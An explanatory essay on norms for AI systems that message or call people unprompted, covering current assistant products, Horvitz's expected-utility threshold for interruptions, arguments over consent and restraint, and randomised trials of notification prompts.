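# Norms for AI systems that contact people unprompted

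## What it means for an AI system to make contact first

Conversational software has mostly responded only after a person sends a message. AI companies now also sell systems that start conversations. These systems send a reminder the evening before a deadline, text a price alert, ask how a job interview went, or phone people who have never heard of the company behind the call.

Contact is unprompted when an AI system messages, notifies or calls someone who has not just addressed it. A reminder requested last week counts because it arrives while the person is doing something else, but an answer that takes twenty minutes to compute does not, because the person is still waiting for it.

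Researchers usually call such systems "proactive". Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, object that people use the word both for plain reminders and for systems that anticipate what a user will need, although the mechanisms and intentions differ. They point to organisational psychology, which defines proactive behaviour as self-initiated, forward-looking and intended to change something. An alarm clock doesn't meet that definition, but it still interrupts people, as does a badly timed reminder. The simpler test of who spoke first therefore better suits a discussion of when contact is justified.

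### Four cases

Unprompted contact falls into four cases, which differ in what the message is for and in who receives it.

A notice that the user asked for, such as a reminder or a scheduled report, is the easiest kind of contact to defend. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the sample request "Let me know when my package is delivered." The user has chosen the subject and often the time. The remaining problems are mostly too many notices or badly timed ones, or a task that the user has forgotten and cannot find.

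A check-in is an unrequested question about how a person is or how something went. Good teachers and nurses check in too, and this is valuable partly because it reaches people who would not have asked for help. A check-in is harder to judge than a reminder. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected twelve open-source code repositories and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. They point out that a user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message was never meant to be helpful, so declining it may feel like rebuffing someone.

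A re-engagement message tries to bring a lapsed or leaving user back to a product. It can look exactly like a check-in. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes guidelines, which Business Insider had seen, for bots that people build in Meta's AI Studio. The sample message wishes the user a harmonious day and asks about new favourite soundtracks; the guidelines give as one aim to "improve re-engagement and user retention". (Meta said its bots write only to people who have written to them first.)

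The rule that triggers a message shows what kind of message it is better than the wording does. "How did the exam go?" is a check-in if the system asks everyone who mentioned an exam, but a re-engagement message if it asks only those who have not opened the app for ten days.

Cold outreach goes to someone with no earlier relationship with the sender. The recipient has never told the system anything, so any information it holds about them came from somewhere else. They also have no account or settings page, so they can't use the controls that protect a user inside an app.

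### One message, step by step

Suppose a student, Hanna, asks her AI assistant on Monday night to help her turn down a concert on Wednesday. She explains that she has an organic chemistry exam at nine on Thursday and is worried about reaction mechanisms, but she does not ask for a reminder.

Whether a system later contacts a user depends first on what it has stored. It may store a fact, such as "organic chemistry exam, Thursday 09:00", and may also store its own conclusion, such as "gets anxious before exams". Feng and colleagues found both practices. GAIA, an open-source assistant, counts only the user's own statements as evidence, while the companion app Miru also saves the model's impressions from the dialogue.

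The next element is the trigger, the event or timer that gives the system an occasion to make contact. The system may set a timer for Wednesday afternoon as soon as Hanna mentions the exam, or react to an email from the faculty about a change of room. It may also run a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the language model at intervals even when the user has sent nothing. Each time, the model receives its notes and an instruction, and produces either a message or a fixed marker that means it will stay silent. According to the *Heartbeat* documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the interval is thirty minutes in most set-ups, and the timer runs day and night unless the owner restricts it to certain hours.

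That makes 48 occasions a day, and nearly all of them should pass without a message. The gate is the step that decides whether a possible message is sent, delayed or dropped. It may be program code or the model's own judgment. OpenClaw's default instruction is not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, so Hanna's remark alone should not lead to a message there. GAIA's instructions likewise have it act unprompted on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, but not on plans the user merely mentioned.

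Other designs would act on the remark, but the plan could then go stale. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a case similar to Hanna's, in which a job interview falls through after the assistant has already planned a good-luck message. A plain timer would send the message anyway, so Yang's framework distinguishes two kinds of planned action. A "Send" action stores finished text and suits delays of seconds or minutes. A "Reconsider" action stores only a time at which the model must reassess the situation, and the model may then send nothing. "Reconsider" is the sensible choice for an exam three days away.

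Control code then checks the model's plan before anything leaves the system. Let *D* be the set of planned actions whose time has come, *A* those that the plan accepts, and *R* those that it cancels, replaces or postpones. The code carries out the plan only if

*A* ⊆ *D*, *A* ∩ *R* = ∅ and *D* ⊆ *A* ∪ *R*.

Every due action gets exactly one outcome, and the model never sends a message merely because its scheduled time has arrived. If Hanna writes on Wednesday that the faculty has postponed the exam, the model considers her news and the pending reminder in a single decision, and it should drop the reminder. The formal conditions guarantee that the model has to deal with the reminder, but not that it does so sensibly.

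A permission check outside the model covers matters unrelated to the exam. It determines whether Hanna has authorised contact at all, whether it is within her quiet hours (when no unprompted message may arrive), and whether the system has reached its frequency cap (the limit on unprompted messages in a given period).

Yang's design also includes the reverse of a frequency cap: a user can switch on a limit on silence, which sets a deadline for the next contact. Once the deadline arrives and the permission check allows contact, the next valid plan must include a message, even if the model has found nothing worth writing about. Yang includes this rule because a model that chose silence at every wake-up would end the conversation for good. But a message sent to meet a deadline is hard to justify by its content, so it matters a lot that the user chose the setting knowingly.

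Many working systems do less checking than this before they contact someone. Among the repositories that Feng and colleagues read, the assistant Sentient has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends by default, pushing any output to the user's phone unless it contains the marker for silence.

If the gate opens, the model composes the message from what the system has stored. Hanna might read, "Your organic chemistry exam is tomorrow at nine. Shall we go through two mechanisms before dinner?" This is useful if the memory is right. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI warned that its first daily-update feature might give users tips for a project they had already completed. A message built on the inferred note, such as "I know you panic before exams", would be worse, because Hanna would learn from a notification that the system had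 drawn a conclusion about her.

The channel an AI system uses to deliver a message changes how the message affects the recipient. A card inside an app waits until the user opens it, while a push notification may light up a student's phone on a library table in front of her classmates. Recipients also need to see why a message came, and products have not always made this clear. Cubbins reported for the site PiunikaWeb that some ChatGPT users could not tell whether a bug, a scheduled task or a new feature had made the app write first.

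The last step is to record the response. Hanna may accept the offer, swipe it away, ignore it, or write that she would rather not discuss exams. Systems handle refusals very differently. In the companion N.E.K.O, declining a game only lengthens the wait before the next invitation. GAIA's prompt instructs the model not to repeat a declined offer, so the refusal holds as long as the model complies. Miru records the user's responses to earlier messages in its notes on the relationship. Silence is the hardest response to record, because it looks the same whether the student is busy revising or annoyed.

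### What language models changed

Phones showed unprompted notifications long before AI models wrote them. An ordinary push notification comes from a template. Somebody writes "Time to practise!" with a slot for the name, somebody else sets a rule for who gets it, and every user who meets the rule gets the same sentence. A manager can read all the templates in an afternoon, but nobody can read in advance what a model will write to a million people using different stored memories for each one. Anyone who wants to check such a system therefore has to look at its rules, its stored data and samples of what it has sent.

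Template systems could already time their messages statistically, usually from past clicks, but a model can use the details of a person's life. It can take into account that the exam starts at nine and that Hanna works until six, and it can drop the message if the reason for it no longer applies.

The larger change is probably that a person can reply to a model's message and start a conversation, whereas a template leads to a screen. Hanna can ask her question about mechanisms on the spot. A sales system also gets a second and a third turn to persuade, which a recorded sales call never had. The system must also interpret refusals. In Leon, another of the open-source assistants that Feng and colleagues inspected, a model first judges whether the user's answer counts as a refusal, and it could mistake a "maybe later" for a refusal or fail to recognize it as one.

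### What is in use in late 2026

OpenAI announced a daily briefing called Pulse in September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Each night Pulse researched topics drawn from a user's chats, memory and feedback, and showed the results as cards in the morning. OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and moved daily briefings into scheduled tasks, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). OpenAI explained the change on the feature's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, saying that proactive help works best when it is personal, leads to action and lets the user steer.

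Scheduled tasks now run at set times, watch for changes, or respond to events in Gmail, Slack and GitHub. OpenAI allows 3 active tasks on a free account and 15 on the Pro plan, and paying users can run a task as often as once an hour. Users can pause or delete any task. Most tasks exist because somebody created them, but connecting a bank account may create a weekly finance update that the user never requested.

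Dots are personal agents that run in the background of ChatGPT and take on continuing responsibilities. OpenAI launched them in September for Pro subscribers (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*) and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask", for instance by noticing that a television bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starting a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also send updates, photos and voice notes through a phone's ordinary messaging app (Sood 2026, *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot can text only its own user, so it cannot do cold outreach this way.

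Google took a similar path, adding scheduled actions to its Gemini app in June 2025. In *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app*, Citron (2025) presented them as a way to wake up to a summary of calendar and email. Google's *Daily Brief* now gives paying adults in the United States one overview each morning, drawn from Gmail, Calendar and earlier chats. Users can't choose the time. They must first connect those accounts and turn on memory, and Google says the brief then works automatically until they switch it off. The brief appears in the app's sidebar, which makes it a mild form of contact. Gemini Tasks is more direct. In a test version of Google's messaging app, it texts users price-drop alerts, delivery updates and subscription reminders, according to *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration* (Sood, 2026).

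Anthropic's version is the closest to a notice the user asked for. In *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, the user describes a job and how often it should run, reviews the name, schedule and instructions Claude proposes, and clicks to confirm.

Companies have a clear reason to want their assistants to speak first. Siegler (2026) argues in *The AI Assistant Wars* that earlier assistants suffered from a blank-page problem, which an assistant can help overcome by starting the conversation. This is an investor's commentary, but it fits the sequence of launches. On this account, even a helpful message serves the company's interest in getting people to use the product, so the distinction between checking in on users and trying to re-engage them matters even for ordinary products.

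Open-source agents leave more of the choice to whoever installs them. OpenClaw sends an occasional "anything you need?" message only if the owner has opted in by creating a scheduled job for it. Companion chatbots, which are AI personas built for a continuing relationship, include commercial apps such as Replika and Character.AI, but people also build their own by adding memory and scheduled wake-ups to general models. These builders no longer need to be engineers. Six of the ten whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had no programming experience when they began.

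AI sales callers are an extreme case because the customer who sets up the agent is the seller, and the person called had no part in setting it up. Companies use these voice agents to call lists of telephone numbers, pitch in a synthetic voice, answer questions and book appointments.

These products' permissions differ. Claude's scheduled tasks require a click, Google's brief starts once its conditions are met, and OpenAI turns dots on by default for its Enterprise customers. The *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) describes a research workshop that asked when initiative is warranted, what evidence should justify it and how users can contest it. If strangers are included as well as users, the question is who may start a conversation, for what reason, how often, and who can stop it.

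## When an interruption is worth its cost: the theory

When an AI system contacts someone unprompted, it can't be sure that the person wants the message. Decision theory handles such choices by giving each possible outcome a value and weighting it by its probability. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz applied this method to software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Recent work on proactive assistants, including Yang's, still cites his account.

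### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or arrange a meeting because of it. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment without asking.

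The program may act or not, and the user may want help or not, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz assigns each a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. For a message, let *p* be the probability that the recipient wants it, given what the system knows. The expected utilities are then

EU(send) = *p* · u(send, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(send, unwanted)

EU(silence) = *p* · u(silence, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(silence, unwanted)

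Plotted against *p*, these are two straight lines, and they cross at the probability where sending and silence are equally good. To find it, let *G* be the gain from sending a wanted message instead of staying silent, and *L* the loss from sending an unwanted one:

*G* = u(send, wanted) − u(silence, wanted)

*L* = u(silence, unwanted) − u(send, unwanted)

Subtracting the second expected utility from the first leaves *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. When *G* and *L* are both positive, this is greater than zero exactly when

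*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose a wanted reminder has a value of 4 to a student and an unwanted one causes a loss of 1. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.2, so a system that is 30% sure she wants the reminder should send it, although it will be wrong more often than right. If the same message would wake her, the loss might be 6, and the threshold would rise to 6/10, or 0.6. Horvitz makes the general point that the threshold depends on the situation, rising when the user is deep in another task, because a mistaken intrusion then does more harm, and falling when the user is rushed and would suffer more from missing help.

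*G* is measured relative to sending nothing, so it depends on what would happen without the message. If the student has already set an alarm for her exam, even a perfectly accurate reminder gains her almost nothing.

### Asking first

Horvitz adds a third line to the graph for asking the user before acting. A needless question usually annoys less than a needless action, but a question also delays help that the user does want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that silence is worth 0, sending is worth 4 if the user wants the message and −1 if not, and asking is worth 3 and −0.4 in the same two cases. Silence is then best when the probability that the user wants the message is below about 0.12, asking is best from there to about 0.38, and sending is best above that.

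LookOut could ask without much disruption because the user was already at the screen reading the email. Users could say "not now" or "go away", and the animated assistant nodded and vanished. If nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and left.

Asking loses this advantage when the question is unprompted. "Would you like some help with your exam?" interrupts the user just as the help would. If a needless question also counts as a loss of 1, asking is never the best choice, because it brings less benefit than sending when the message is wanted and does as much harm when it isn't. A better time to ask is during a conversation the user has started. An assistant that hears about an exam on Monday can ask then whether to write on Wednesday. If the user says yes, they have opted in, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what they want. Asking later still makes sense before a more serious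 step, such as requesting a refund in the user's name.

### Waiting for a better moment

A system can also delay a message. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a policy called bounded deferral, which holds an alert while the person is busy and delivers it when they become free or a set time limit runs out, whichever comes first. They examined three working days of data from 113 colleagues, each of whom had set rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within one or two minutes. A message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one, so the average wait is slightly longer, about 53 seconds on their figures.

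The same team used logs of two people's email from one working week to calculate the effect of delaying alerts by up to four minutes. The delay would have cut the number of alerts that arrived while they were busy from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other, though neither person worked with the delay.

How long to wait depends on how fast the message loses value. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, write *c* for the cost of interrupting a busy person and *f*(*t*) for the value a message has lost after a delay of *t*. In their main case, a busy person becomes free at a constant rate λ, and the expected cost of waiting keeps falling as long as

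*f*′(*t*) < λ*c*.

The left side is the value lost with each further minute of delay. The right side is the chance per minute that the person becomes free, multiplied by the interruption cost this would save. If busy spells last a minute on average, λ is 1 per minute, and a short wait is worthwhile unless each minute of delay loses more value than an interruption would, which is true of few messages. Some messages, such as a reminder to leave for a train, lose their value suddenly. The best time limit for these is the point where the loss begins to steepen, unless waiting until the person is free, however long that takes, has a lower average cost.

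Some moments within a task are also better for interruptions than others. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) had twelve people plan routes, edit documents and sort emails while a window with a news article interrupted them. Earlier measurements of pupil size had shown where in each task mental workload was lowest and highest. In the editing task, the best moment came after the last correction and before saving, and the worst came between placing the cursor and typing. The best moments were only a few seconds away from the others, but people took 2.06 seconds to resume work after interruptions at the best moments, compared with 6.69 seconds after the worst and 5.66 seconds after random ones.

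The evidence on annoyance is weaker. Annoyance was 18% lower at the best moments than at the worst and 28% lower than at random ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with sixteen people, reported in *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey found much larger reductions of 56% and 43%. In the 2005 experiment, people rated the system's respect for their work at 4.0 when it did not interrupt them, but at only 3.0 when it interrupted at the best moments.

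In both experiments a researcher watched the screen and triggered each interruption by hand. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) describe a program that does this automatically by detecting breakpoints, the boundaries between units of activity. A fine breakpoint might be the switch from editing code to compiling it, and a coarse one the switch from programming to a music player. An urgent message about the current task can go out at a fine breakpoint, while news of general interest can wait for a coarse one. In their earlier tests, reported in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), the statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing the types.

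The work above concerns people at desks, and a sales call can be unwelcome even during a pause in typing. Even so, current AI models seem to neglect the option of waiting. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 93% of the reasons models gave for speaking up in a group chat were based on relevance alone, while 0.14% involved considering whether to speak later.

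### When the sender sets the utilities

Horvitz's utilities measure what the user gains and loses. In a commercial product, however, the company designs the rule for when to interrupt, and that rule may count only part of the user's losses.

Suppose a firm shares the full gain of 4 from a wanted message but bears only a tenth of the user's loss from an unwanted one, so that its *L* is 0.1. By the same formula, it sends a message when *p* is above 0.1/4.1, or about 0.024. Messages with a *p* between 0.024 and 0.2 are therefore sent even though they leave the user worse off on average. At the bottom of that range, 40 of every 41 messages are unwanted, and the user loses nearly 0.9 per message. A system can thus nag users while correctly optimising the firm's payoff, and a more accurate estimate of *p* would not solve the problem, because the firm would still use the wrong threshold.

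A re-engagement message can be worse still. If an unwanted "we miss you" gets some people to open the app, and the firm earns money when they do, then the firm gains from sending it. The firm's *L* is negative and its threshold falls below zero, so by this calculation it should always send. Only an outside constraint, such as a frequency cap, will stop it.

The conflict also affects timing. In Oasis, the interrupting application sets the type of breakpoint and the longest acceptable delay. Iqbal and Bailey assume that applications will set these suitably, but one competing for attention could mark everything urgent. Yang's optional limit on silence raises a related problem because it forces a message out however low *p* is, which amounts to a threshold of zero. That can suit a user who values regular contact for its own sake, but the formula gives a company no reason to choose it for them.

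### Repeated messages and rival senders

The basic rule treats each message as if it were the only one. In practice, a person who has swiped away nine useless notifications may ignore the tenth, or turn them all off. Let *F* be the value that later messages lose because the system sends one now. Sending is then worthwhile only if *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *F*, which gives

*p* > (*L* + *F*) / (*L* + *G*).

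Suppose one more message carries a 1% chance that the student will turn off an app's notifications for good, and the notifications are worth 50 to her. *F* is then 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If useful messages build trust and only useless ones reduce it, this 0.5 belongs in *L* instead, and the threshold is about 0.27. Randomised trials are the way to find out how fast the effect of real prompts declines.

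A firm that wants to keep its customers has a reason to care about *F*, because the firm also loses a user who turns off notifications. Self-interest therefore restrains an assistant's maker more than it restrains a cold caller, who may never call the same number again.

Competition between senders weakens even that restraint. Suppose the student gets notifications from twenty equally useful apps and silences her whole phone after one message too many. Each app bears only a twentieth of the resulting loss, so a firm that counts her immediate annoyance in full but only its own share of the lasting damage sets its threshold at 0.205 instead of 0.3. Twenty such firms will together send too much, even though none is acting in bad faith. Adamczyk and Bailey warned that even well-meaning applications can overload people. Unwanted calls do similar damage, since a person who stops answering unknown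 numbers will also miss calls from the clinic.

One answer is a single gate for each person that ranks messages from all sources. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of an assistant that detects a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user has not moved for hours. The warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the school messages can come later. If the family messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, the order would change. No single app could rank these, because each has access only to its own messages. But whoever runs the gate controls access to the person's attention, so it matters even more whose utilities the gate uses.

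### Arguments for restraint

The formula has no term for permission. Under the rule, a stranger should send a message whenever it is likely enough to be useful, even if the recipient never agreed to hear from them. Ferreira instead bases a personal assistant's authority on a standing mandate, a continuing permission that the user can withdraw. Ferreira argues that without one, an assistant's constant presence can become intrusion or surveillance.

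A critic could reply that a broad permission, given once in a settings menu, is weak evidence of consent to any particular message, while asking for consent each time would defeat the purpose of initiative. A reasonable compromise is to ask permission for each kind of contact, so that a user may allow reminders about deadlines and refuse questions about her mood. The system would then consider only the kinds of messages she has allowed, and use the threshold to decide which of those are worth sending. This standard is hardest to meet in cold outreach, because the sender has no earlier conversation in which to ask.

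A related argument is that people's attention is their own, so a benefit to them does not by itself entitle anyone to interrupt them, just as a neighbour may not let himself into a house to fix a dripping tap. As an absolute rule, this would forbid too much, because most people are glad when a stranger tells them they have dropped a wallet. That contact is brief, serves only the recipient, and concerns something they would plainly want to know. A sales pitch usually lacks these features. The argument therefore supports a strong presumption against uninvited contact, which a clear and important benefit to the recipient can overcome.

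The cost of contacting people matters because it used to limit the number of messages. Suppose a sale earns a firm $40 and one call in a thousand succeeds. Each call then earns 4 cents on average. A human caller who costs a dollar per call loses money, but a voice agent that costs 2 cents makes a profit, which doesn't account for the interruption to the 999 people who didn't buy. Low cost could also let a clinic check on every patient after an operation, including those no nurse has time to ring. It is therefore a reason to limit volume and make senders bear more of the recipients' losses, but a poor reason to oppose unprompted contact altogether.

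Refusal is the remaining difficulty. Feng and colleagues noted that turning down a "thinking of you" message can feel like a rebuff, so *L* includes the discomfort of saying no. This discomfort also distorts the evidence, because the system may record a polite reply as a sign that the message was welcome and send more. Friends and nurses are also hard to refuse, and that doesn't mean they should never call. But a companion chatbot can repeat the approach every day at almost no cost, and its operator may profit from the reply. A control outside the conversation would let a user stop the messages without turning down the persona that sent them.

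### Arguments for initiative

To get help that is given only on request, a person has to notice the problem, know that help exists, and have the energy and nerve to ask. People who are ill, ashamed or new to a situation may lack any of these. They lose a lot when no one contacts them, so *G* is large for them. If a check-in is worth 40 to someone who needs it and −1 to someone who doesn't, the threshold is 1/41, or about 0.024.

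A sender can have a low threshold for contacting people because their need is serious or because, like a nagging firm, it is indifferent to them. We cannot tell which from the number of unwanted messages alone. A company could also defend almost any volume of contact by claiming that its messages matter enormously to a few people. The argument from unmet need therefore depends on evidence that those people exist and that the messages help them.

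It also depends on *L* staying small for everyone else. A general question such as "How are you getting on after the operation?" may do little harm to a patient who is recovering well. "You seem depressed", sent to people with a 2.4% probability of depression, would be false and possibly hurtful for 40 out of 41 of them.

Notifications also save effort. In a two-week field study of office workers' email alerts, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that people preferred to keep the alerts despite the disruption, because without them they had to keep checking for new mail themselves.

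Another argument is that staying silent is also a choice. Horvitz's model supports this because it assigns utilities to inaction, which can be the worse option. If an assistant with access to a user's messages sees that a flight has been cancelled and doesn't tell them, the user may well blame it for the missed connection.

This argument has two limits. First, most people hold someone responsible for staying silent mainly when that person had taken on the job of watching, as a lifeguard does. By that standard, a travel assistant that ignores the cancellation fails its user, while a recipe app that ignores it does nothing wrong. Second, a system can choose to stay silent only about information it already has, so a company that takes the argument far enough will find reasons to read more email and track more movements in order to be helpful. The duty to speak should follow from the access a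 user has granted, and should not be used to justify demanding more.

### Can anyone know the utilities?

The rule depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*, which partly answers the objection that the numbers in these examples are invented and the real ones can't be measured. Horvitz points out that a designer who chooses a threshold directly still implies a set of utilities. For example, a system that sends a message whenever it is at least 5% confident that the message is wanted treats an unwanted message as one nineteenth as bad as a missed one, and its users can say whether they agree.

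The harder objection is that the estimates will be wrong. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. He and Johnson Apacible later asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption in different situations, as Achloptas and Horvitz describe. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) measured the cost by how long people took to resume their work. This measure is objective, but it doesn't capture irritation or the feeling of being watched.

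At scale, a system can most obviously learn from what people do with its messages. It can learn, for example, that a user opens deadline reminders and swipes away everything sent before nine. This evidence can replace an average that suits nobody. If an unwanted message causes a loss of 1 for half the users and 6 for the other half, a single threshold based on the average loss of 3.5 is 0.47, which is too strict for the first half and too lax for the second.

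Responses are still a biased guide. An opened message may have been useful, alarming or just intriguing. People who found the contact unbearable may have deleted the app, so later data leave them out. There are also no responses to messages the system held back, so the data can't show whether its silence did harm. A micro-randomised trial decides at random, at each of many moments, whether to send a prompt, which lets researchers compare sending with not sending. The results still depend on which outcome the researchers measure. If they count only how often people return to the app, they will estimate the firm's gain and omit the recipient's loss.

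## Randomised trials of prompts and check-ins

Over the past decade, health researchers have run trials that compare sending a prompt with sending nothing, mostly with apps that remind people to walk, eat less salt or record what they drink. Most of these apps choose from prewritten texts, so the trials are evidence about prompts in general more than about AI. Trials of check-ins made by a person are older, and in a few recent trials an AI system checks in by phone.

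### How a micro-randomised trial works

An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person once, either to get the app or not. Researchers learn whether the app as a whole worked, but not whether the prompts contributed anything, or whether they helped at lunchtime and annoyed people after dinner. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed randomising again at every moment when the app could send a prompt.

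One example is HeartSteps, a phone app that works with an activity-tracking wristband and suggests a short walk or a break from sitting. On five occasions a day, from the morning commute to the hours after dinner, the app sends a suggestion with a probability of 40%, so a participant gets about two a day. Over six weeks, each person is randomised 5 × 42 = 210 times. The researchers then compare how far people walk just after a suggestion with how far they walk just after an occasion when the app sent nothing.

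Chance decides which moments get a suggestion, so the moments with and without one contain, on average, the same share of rainy afternoons and busy days. Each person also serves partly as their own comparison, so a fairly small group can give a useful estimate. Because randomisation continues to the last day, researchers can also see whether a suggestion has the same effect in week six as in week one.

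When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether someone opened an app, researchers usually report a risk ratio:

RR = P(outcome | message sent) / P(outcome | no message sent)

Both probabilities cover only moments when the person was available, for instance wearing the wristband and not already messaged that day. A ratio of 1 means the message made no difference, and 1.04 means it made the outcome 4% more likely.

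Klasnja and colleagues distinguish the proximal outcome, which a single message should change soon after it arrives, from the distal outcome, the lasting change the programme is meant to produce. In HeartSteps, the proximal outcome is the number of steps someone takes shortly after a suggestion, and the distal outcome is about 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week.

Every participant in this design gets both messages and silence. If the messages gradually wear someone down, outcomes worsen in the silent moments too, so comparing the two misses this harm, which is the term *F* in the decision rule. Measuring *F* takes a separate group that gets no messages, and not every trial has one.

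### Steps, salt and mood

The HeartSteps trial followed 44 adults for six weeks. An activity suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The effect was 167 steps at the start of the study but shrank over time. Suggestions to go for a walk added 59 steps on average and 271 at the start, while suggestions to get up and move around had no detectable effect. At two suggestions a day, the average gain comes to about 70 steps a day, and Klasnja and colleagues put the recommended level of activity at roughly 10,000.

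*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects from a much larger trial. It analysed 287 people with high blood pressure over six months, with 187,517 randomisations. Each person got about one notification a day, on either exercise or lower-salt food, and the software adapted the text to things like the weather and the person's mobility. Exercise notifications changed steps in the next hour by an estimated +1% (confidence interval −2% to +4%). Dietary notifications did not increase the lower-salt choices that people logged over the next day.

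A dietary notification did nearly double app use in the following hour, and although this effect declined over the six months, it never disappeared. The programme as a whole, which also included goals and feedback, had raised activity by 489 steps a day and cut sodium by 285 milligrams a day compared with a control group, though it did not lower blood pressure more than the control. Perhaps the app itself changed behaviour and the notifications only led people to it, or perhaps the notifications worked too slowly for a one-hour window to catch. Golbus and colleagues consider both explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. Their participants also already walked about 7,400 steps a day. Among those who walked less than average, exercise notifications added 4%, but this came from an exploratory analysis.

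Mood is closer to what a check-in is supposed to affect. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 373 adults in a 60-day texting programme based on techniques from cognitive and dialectical behavioural therapy. Each day the software randomly sent one of six kinds of advice or none, and three hours later it asked participants to rate their mood from 1 to 9. No kind of advice raised the average rating by more than 0.06 points. Two kinds seemed to help people in poorer health when sent in the morning, but the researchers tested many combinations, so this result needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

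The full programme had 1,121 participants, and over the 60 days their symptoms of depression fell by 25% and their anxiety by 24%. But the people who got advice did not improve significantly more than the people who got none. Everyone might have improved anyway, since people tend to sign up for such programmes when they feel bad. The daily question about mood, which went to all the groups, might also have been what helped. No group went without messages, so we can't tell from this trial which explanation is right.

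*A pilot effectiveness study* of activity prompts for parents and young children, published in January 2026, has the same gap. Researchers sent parents seven texts a day for two weeks and randomised what came with each text. The trial can compare one kind of text with another, but it has no moments without a text. By contrast, in *Feasibility of mHealth Strategies to Promote Use of Wrist-Worn Alcohol Biosensors*, a 2025 protocol for young adults with HIV, researchers plan to send nothing at a third of the decision points, partly to learn when sending nothing is best.

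### Getting people to open the app

Prompts affect app use more reliably than they affect health, although the size of the effect varies a lot. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018) studied 1,255 users of JOOL, a commercial well-being app for employees, over 89 days. At most once a day, the app gave each available user a 50% chance of receiving a health tip. A tip made users 3.9% more likely to record how they were doing within the next 24 hours (RR 1.039, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.08). The estimate was 8.7% at weekends and 2.5% on weekdays, but that difference could be due to chance.

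Unlike HeartSteps, the JOOL trial found no significant decline over its twelve weeks. This may be because JOOL sent far fewer messages, and fewer still to people who had stopped using it. The company worried that frequent prompts would make inactive users turn off notifications or delete the app, so it left fifteen days between draws for anyone who had been away for more than thirty days. Re-engagement messages, by contrast, are sent because the user has been away.

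The strongest immediate effect comes from a trial of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) followed 350 new users for thirty days and randomised what the app sent each of them at eight every evening. On 40% of evenings it sent nothing. On the others it sent either its standard request to complete the drinks diary or one of thirty new messages. Users opened the app within the hour on 3.6% of evenings without a notification, compared with 13.1% after the standard message and 12.2% after a new one. After adjustment, a notification made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app in that hour.

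Over a full day, the gap in app openings narrowed to about 35% against 28%. In percentage points, it was roughly a quarter smaller than in the first hour, which suggests that some people would have opened the app later anyway.

Bell and colleagues also gave 98 other users no notifications and 121 others the standard message every day, a comparison that most micro-randomised trials lack. The median user in the group without notifications stopped using the app after 7 days, compared with 11 days in each of the two groups that got them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for 2,000 participants and recruited 598, so they may have missed a real difference. People who got no notifications used the app in slightly longer sessions, with a median of 43 seconds against about 35. A company that looked only at the first hour would conclude that its notifications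 worked very well, but the later figures don't clearly support that. The trial also can't show whether anybody drank less, because the diary entries were too unreliable to use.

Language models might slow the decline that HeartSteps found, if people lose interest because the messages are repetitive. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a deployment in which a model wrote daily messages that referred to participants' exams, workloads and moods. One began, "It seems like a late start has you feeling a bit unproductive today." That is less repetitive than a template, but it also includes a judgment about someone's day. Variety alone may not be enough, since thirty new messages did no better than one repeated sentence in the Drink Less trial.

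### Batches and silence

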